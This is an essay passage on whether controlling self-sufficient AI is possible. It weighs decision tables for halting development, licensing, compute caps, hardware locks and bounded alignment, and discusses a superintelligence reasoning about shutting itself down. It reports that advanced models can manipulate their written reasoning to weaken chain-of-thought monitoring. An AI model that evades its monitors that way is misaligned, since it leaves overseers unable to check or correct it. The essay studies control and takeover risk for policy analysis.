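*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar danger without any claim about silicon. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them, even if no AI plans to seize power. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. The losses can reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need people can use their wealth to shape laws and culture.

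This argument resembles *No People as Pets*, since in both, humans are in danger once nobody needs their work. But Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that the outcome is certain, or that no method could prevent it. They call for ways to measure how much influence people still have, and for rules that preserve it, while admitting that nobody yet has a convincing plan. Their argument also applies much earlier, because people could lose most of their power while technicians still kept the machines running. Some might then be unable to afford food or land, even though the planet's air and temperature still suited them. The argument does not depend on what chips are made of, so it could be correct even if step 7 is false.

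## What unsolvability would mean for building controllable AI

Governments and companies will have to decide what to build before anyone settles whether control is possible. They can still ask how likely the problem is to be unsolvable, and what the consequences would be of wrongly treating it as solvable or as unsolvable.

### Four possible findings

Petillo's three cases become four once "impossible" is divided into impossible in practice and impossible in principle.

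If control is easy, existing techniques would keep self-sufficient machinery safe, and governments would need to regulate it only for ordinary reasons such as fraud. If control is hard but solvable, research into it is very valuable, and so is anything that gives researchers more time.

Under either of the other two findings, the machinery should not be built, but the length of the ban differs. If people merely lack the skill, time or money to control it, the ban should last until that changes, and research should continue in the meantime. If control is impossible in principle, the ban has to be permanent, and any money spent on controlling such machinery is wasted. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* concludes that a proof of impossibility would shift priorities from making AGI safe to restricting its development.

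Even then, much safety research would keep its value. The proof would cover only self-sufficient learning machinery, and today's models still depend on people.

### At what credence stopping wins

Suppose everyone could jointly choose either to continue towards self-sufficient machinery or to stop short of it and keep other kinds of AI. For illustration, let stopping be worth 0, extinction −100, and machinery that stays safe +50. If the chance of extinction is r, continuing is worth 50(1 − r) − 100r.

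| Finding | Chance of extinction if people continue | Value of continuing | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | +48.5 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 20% | +20 | 0 |
| Impossible in practice | 90% | −85 | 0 |
| Impossible in principle | 100% | −100 | 0 |

The third row is below 100% because people might be lucky with a design that nobody could certify.

Someone might think that a solvable problem is three times as likely to be hard as easy, and that the two kinds of impossibility are equally likely. For them, continuing is worth about +27 on average if the problem is solvable and −92.5 if it isn't, so stopping becomes the better choice once they put the probability of unsolvability above about 23%.

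That threshold depends heavily on how good success would be:

| Value of success (extinction = −100) | Stopping wins above a credence of |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 25 | 6% |
| 10 | 0% |

In the last row, stopping wins even if the problem is certainly solvable, because the risk in the hard case outweighs the gain.

"Success" here means the extra benefit of self-sufficient machinery over AI that still needs people. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that controllable tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. If that is right, the extra benefit is small and the lower rows apply. Someone who believes that only self-sufficient machines will end poverty or disease will prefer the upper rows.

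The calculation leaves out rivals and timing. A company that stops while others continue removes very little of the risk, so the value of stopping alone could be far below 0. If extinction would take most of Landry's 500 years, someone who cares mainly about people alive today would count it as less bad than −100 and accept a higher credence before stopping.

### What a few years' delay is worth

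With a credence of 20% and success worth 50, continuing has an expected value of about +3, slightly better than stopping for good. Waiting a few years might be better than either.

Suppose each year of delay costs 1% of the value of success, so that five years cost 2.5 points. During that time researchers investigate whether control is possible. If it isn't, they have a chance d of establishing this, and they never do so by mistake. The investigation then saves

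0.2 × d × 92.5 = 18.5d

points on average, which is more than the delay costs if d is above about 14%. If d is 30%, the net gain is about 3 points, which roughly doubles the value of the original plan. If the researchers find nothing, credence in unsolvability falls only from 20% to 15%, so a failed search would be weak reassurance.

Delay also helps if the problem is hard but solvable. This case has a probability of 60% here, so if five more years of research cut its risk from 20% to 15%, the overall risk would fall by 3 percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile even if nobody looked for an impossibility proof.

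Ellen's proposal to spend a few million dollars investigating the hypothesis that no solution exists is therefore easy to defend. The research would cost little, and people could begin it without pausing AI development. Pausing development until the research produced an answer would cost much more.

### Different reasons for the same ban

Ellen bases his case for stopping on the precautionary principle. In *The Control Problem*, he reasons that there are many more ways to break the conditions people depend on than to maintain them. He also points out that the only direct test is to build the machinery and see whether people die, and that nobody could repeat this test after a failure.

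Mitchell Porter, the commenter who raised the example of cattle in India, thought the claim of logical impossibility weakened this case. He argued that Ellen had at best shown that the problem was unsolvable in practice. If Porter were arguing for a ban, he would say that making such AI is unwise and hubristic. Ellen agreed that practical unsolvability would be enough to justify restricting corporate AI development now.

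The decision table supports Porter, since moving from −85 to −100 hardly affects the choice. Overclaiming can also drive away allies. Petillo gave similar advice to StopAI, a protest group, suggesting that it reduce its long argument for a 99% chance of extinction to a bullet point with a link. But the stronger claim would matter later. If a ban rests on practical difficulty, any company can ask for an exemption by announcing a breakthrough. A proof of impossibility would let regulators reject such requests, as patent offices reject perpetual motion machines.

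Yudkowsky supports restraint for a different reason. Ellen quotes two of his remarks. In 2008 he wrote that a problem may come to seem less impossible after a year or five of study. In 2022 he listed reasons why people were not on course to solve this one in time, but denied making "a much stronger claim about things that are impossible in principle". Ellen asks whether the field made progress in between or mainly discovered more problems. Either answer is consistent with Yudkowsky's position, because a problem can be solvable with a century of work and still be hopeless on the present schedule.

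Yudkowsky and Ellen could therefore support the same ban but disagree about what to do while it lasts. Yudkowsky values the time because researchers could use it to find a solution. If Ellen is right, they will never find one for self-sufficient machinery, and lifting the ban when people feel ready will lead to disaster.

Petillo proposes replacing the question "How can AI be made safely?" with "Which AIs can be made safely?" The second question seems more useful because it leaves open whether every kind of AI that companies want to build can be made safely.

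### Whether safety work makes the failure worse

A safety measure can do harm if it only postpones a failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that safety research may have the same effect on AI, from four premises:

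1. AI will at some point fail, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

People should therefore not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

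Ellen's history of the field offers some support for the third premise. He complains that people who worried about AI safety helped finance the companies now racing to build AGI, and cites early money from the investor Jaan Tallinn for DeepMind, $30 million from Open Philanthropy for OpenAI, and $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for Anthropic. Petillo describes another way safety work could backfire. If companies test only enough to avoid public embarrassment, they will catch the clumsy rogue systems and release the clever ones, much as weeding rice fields favoured the grass that looked like rice.

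Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on people and devices that sometimes fail, which limits its reliability. They also argue that safety requires increasing precision, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes exceed safety by chance, and the later this happened, the more damage it would do.

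The cap on reliability is the most important part of this answer, because if the yearly risk of failure can't fall below some fixed level, failure is eventually certain. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to expect such a minimum risk for disasters that kill 10,000 people, which are far easier to cause than extinction.

Other critics reject the second premise, arguing that people can limit the damage of a failure, as a net does under a climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it, but they concede that some measures do both. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall. A reliable way to shut an AI down seems to be such a measure.

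The third kind of reply is that later failures matter too. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, since the town is now the first place destroyed, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but doubt that later AI disasters are fixed in advance like these attacks. An early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, just as the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

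This shows a gap in their argument. An early fall helps the climber only if she then gives up or climbs differently. If she repeats the climb, she will have been injured and will still fall from the top. Similarly, small AI disasters are useful only if people respond by changing course, and people who would do that after 10,000 deaths might be persuaded to do it before.

Cappelen and colleagues note that if damage has a maximum, such as human extinction, their argument that delaying failure makes it worse applies only until a failure might reach that maximum. Once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, postponing the failure no longer makes it deadlier and gives people more years to live, so safety measures that only delay failure are then worth having.

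The argument is therefore a better reason to stop developing AI than to withhold safety research. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware among its possible consequences. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for stopping AI development until people have had a proper conversation about safety.

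### Keeping AI dependent on people

Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't apply to machinery that cannot run without humans, so the simplest way to avoid its conclusion is to preserve that dependence. The machinery would have to be truly unable to run without humans, because a machine economy that employs them by choice could dismiss them.

Aguirre describes hardware that could help. A cryptographic lock could limit an AI chip to a set amount of computation before it needs a new licence from a regulator or another outside party. Withholding the licence would switch the AI off. Each chip could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list. These locks would work only as long as the machinery could neither break them nor make chips without them, so people would also have to keep control of chip manufacturing.

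The race to automate would make this arrangement harder to maintain, especially if each company and country assumed that people elsewhere were still doing some essential job. Dependence on people would also protect their lives better than their power, because they could lose most of their influence while remaining necessary, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns.

OpenAI has moved slightly in this direction. In October 2025 it announced the goal of building an AI that could conduct research entirely on its own by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki later predicted only that AI might by then do a significant share of the research alongside human scientists. They objected to full automation mainly as a bad future for society, and did not claim that people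 must stay in the supply chain to prevent extinction.

### Narrow tools and frozen models

Builders could also leave out one of the abilities that make AI dangerous. Aguirre argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would allow many systems that have only one or two of these. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions, on any subject, is general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, and reduce their liability if they could show that one of the three was missing or manageable.

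Aguirre admits that the boundary is hard to maintain, because improving a system in one respect tends to improve it in the others. A very capable system that only gives advice may need little more than a simple program around it to start acting on its own.

As a backstop, Aguirre proposes capping the computation that goes into any AI model at 10²⁷ operations. Better algorithms would weaken this cap over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall roughly a hundredfold in five years, and regulators would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ operations to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

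Frozen models also fall outside Ellen's definition, but companies replace them every few months with successors trained on new data. The sequence of models therefore keeps changing, and its safety depends on the people who choose each successor. This process is much closer to dog breeding than to the unsupervised selection that Landry and Ellen fear, provided that people keep making the choice and understand what they are choosing.

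Aguirre's own reason for ruling out superintelligence is too weak to justify the policy. He compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. He also overstates Ashby's law, citing it as showing that a controller needs as many knobs as the system has degrees of freedom. His tools are still a sensible choice for anyone who thinks controlling superintelligence is doubtful rather than impossible.

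### Bounded alignment

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) agrees that complete control of AGI is impossible even in principle but doesn't conclude that people must never build it. He defines bounded alignment as behaviour that is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. He argues that people should expect no more of AGI than they do of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

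Minai argues that useful agents need abilities that also make them dangerous. An obedient, transparent agent that waits for instructions can't handle unexpected situations. He thinks even a robot waiter would need autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, and that any agent with those abilities could deceive or disobey. He exaggerates what waiting tables requires, but the conflict between usefulness and control is real for machinery that has to run an economy by itself.

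Minai would make AGI agents think more like animals, so that people and agents could understand each other. He would also build in some fixed limits and teach values in stages from the start of training, as parents do with children. Companies now mostly train a capable model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves.

These ideas might well produce better-behaved machines, but "almost always" is a dangerous standard for a very large number of machines. Minai expects millions or billions of independent agents. If each of a billion agents had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of causing human extinction, the total risk would be about 0.1% a year, or 39% over 500 years. To keep the 500-year risk to 1%, each agent's yearly risk could be no more than one in 50 trillion. Humans are imperfectly aligned too, and humanity survives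 partly because hardly anyone has the power to kill everyone.

Bounded alignment also does little to answer Landry and Ellen's argument, because Minai expects the values of learning agents to change and admits that even deep alignment may fail under stress or as the environment changes. He concludes that people must either live with this risk or hope that true AGI never arrives, but they could also decide not to build it.

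### When a demand for proof becomes a ban

Aguirre would require licences for AI, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. Developers of the most capable systems would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before starting development. He uses "guarantee" to mean the probability of something happening, along with a reason to believe that figure. Engineers already provide such guarantees in other safety-critical fields.

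Petillo points out that such a rule becomes a permanent ban if nobody can ever supply the guarantee, however optimistic the legislators were when they passed it. The rule's main attraction is that its effect depends on whether control is possible, so people who disagree about that can all support it, each expecting a different result. If control is easy, developers will soon qualify, and if it is hard, they will have to wait until they have solved it.

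Much depends on what the law accepts as proof:

| What the developer must show | Effect if Ellen is right about uncontainability |
|---|---|
| The system can never cause serious harm | Bans self-sufficient machinery, and many ordinary machines too |
| A sound argument that the risk of extinction stays below a set limit | Bans self-sufficient machinery |
| Tests and expert opinion that satisfy a regulator | Might allow it by mistake |

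The middle standard fits Ellen's claim almost exactly, because uncontainability means no such argument exists. It would also exclude machinery that happened to be safe but couldn't be certified. That loss could be large, though far smaller than extinction.

The last standard is the easiest to pass into law. It is also the easiest to weaken, because a regulator under commercial pressure might decide that a few decades without disaster is enough. Petillo therefore adds the condition that the standards be well chosen and remain uncorrupted.

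Such a rule would put the burden of proof on developers, and it would not depend on the problem being unsolvable. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide some guarantees, perhaps for a program that lets people shut an AI down. But a guarantee that people can shut a machine down today does not cover the machine after it rebuilds its own hardware, so the licence would have to cover that change too.

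### A superintelligence that accepts the argument

If humans can work out that a superintelligence will eventually kill everyone, so can the superintelligence. A reader commenting on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compared the superintelligence to a villager bitten by a werewolf. A shaman tells the villager that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill everyone he loves, and that no cage will hold him. If he cared about the village, he would kill himself first. The reader suggested that an aligned superintelligence that accepted Landry and Ellen's argument would likewise shut itself down.

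Landry objected that the story assumes the very alignment in dispute. He added that a machine that found lasting alignment to be impossible might stop caring about people and pursue some other goal, such as building better machines. The first objection is unfair, because Petillo's summary also assumes a superintelligence that starts out aligned. The outcome in the second is possible, but it doesn't follow from discovering that lasting alignment is impossible. A doctor who learns that a patient can't be cured need not stop caring about the patient, and shutting down would be a way for this machine to achieve its original goal.

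Ellen gave a better reply. He doubted that builders could do more than make a machine pursue particular goals in particular situations, which falls well short of making it care about everything humans need. He also argued that by the time the machine noticed the problem, selection among its parts might already have removed its ability to shut everything down.

Petillo thought the answer depended on when the machine found out. If it was still in a laboratory, it might only have to convince its operators that building superintelligence was a bad idea. If it already ran machinery worldwide, a shutdown could make matters worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would survive and multiply. Another reader thought a more capable villager would also make sure that no werewolf ever bit anyone again. For a superintelligence, that would bring back the danger of acting on a huge scale.

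The machine would also have to be convinced enough to stop running. With the payoffs in the first decision table, a superintelligence that gave the argument a 5% chance of being right would keep running. Builders would do better to ask AI systems the question while people can still switch them off, and to check the reasoning in the answers.

A successful shutdown would not refute Ellen's claim of convergence, which he limits to machinery that persists in some form. But it would mean that people might safely use such machinery for a while, if someone could also guarantee that it would stop in time.

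### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI publicly considered the possibility that alignment is not enough in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it was vastly beyond human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

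OpenAI proposes that leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

This assumes that control is achievable up to some level, and that developers can tell when they have achieved it. Pachocki had already cast doubt on the second assumption in September, when he warned that reading the reasoning AI models write out as they work, one of the main ways of checking them, was becoming less reliable. According to Fortune (2026), advanced models can manipulate this reasoning, and some can complete complex tasks without writing any. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research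 Accelerates* (2026) reported Pachocki's statement that companies might need to slow down when they could no longer confidently show that their systems were safe. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary.

All this fits the view that control is hard but solvable. It would also be a reasonable response to not knowing whether control is possible, as long as the limits stay in place whenever the evidence is missing.

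The choice of measure matters too. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number means better predictions.

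A limit on perplexity would restrict one aspect of intelligence, but Landry and Ellen's argument is about self-sufficiency, which a less intelligent model may have even if a brilliant one doesn't. To guard against the danger they describe, an agreement would also need to limit how much of the supply chain machines can run on their own. If Ellen is right, no evidence could justify lifting that limit completely.
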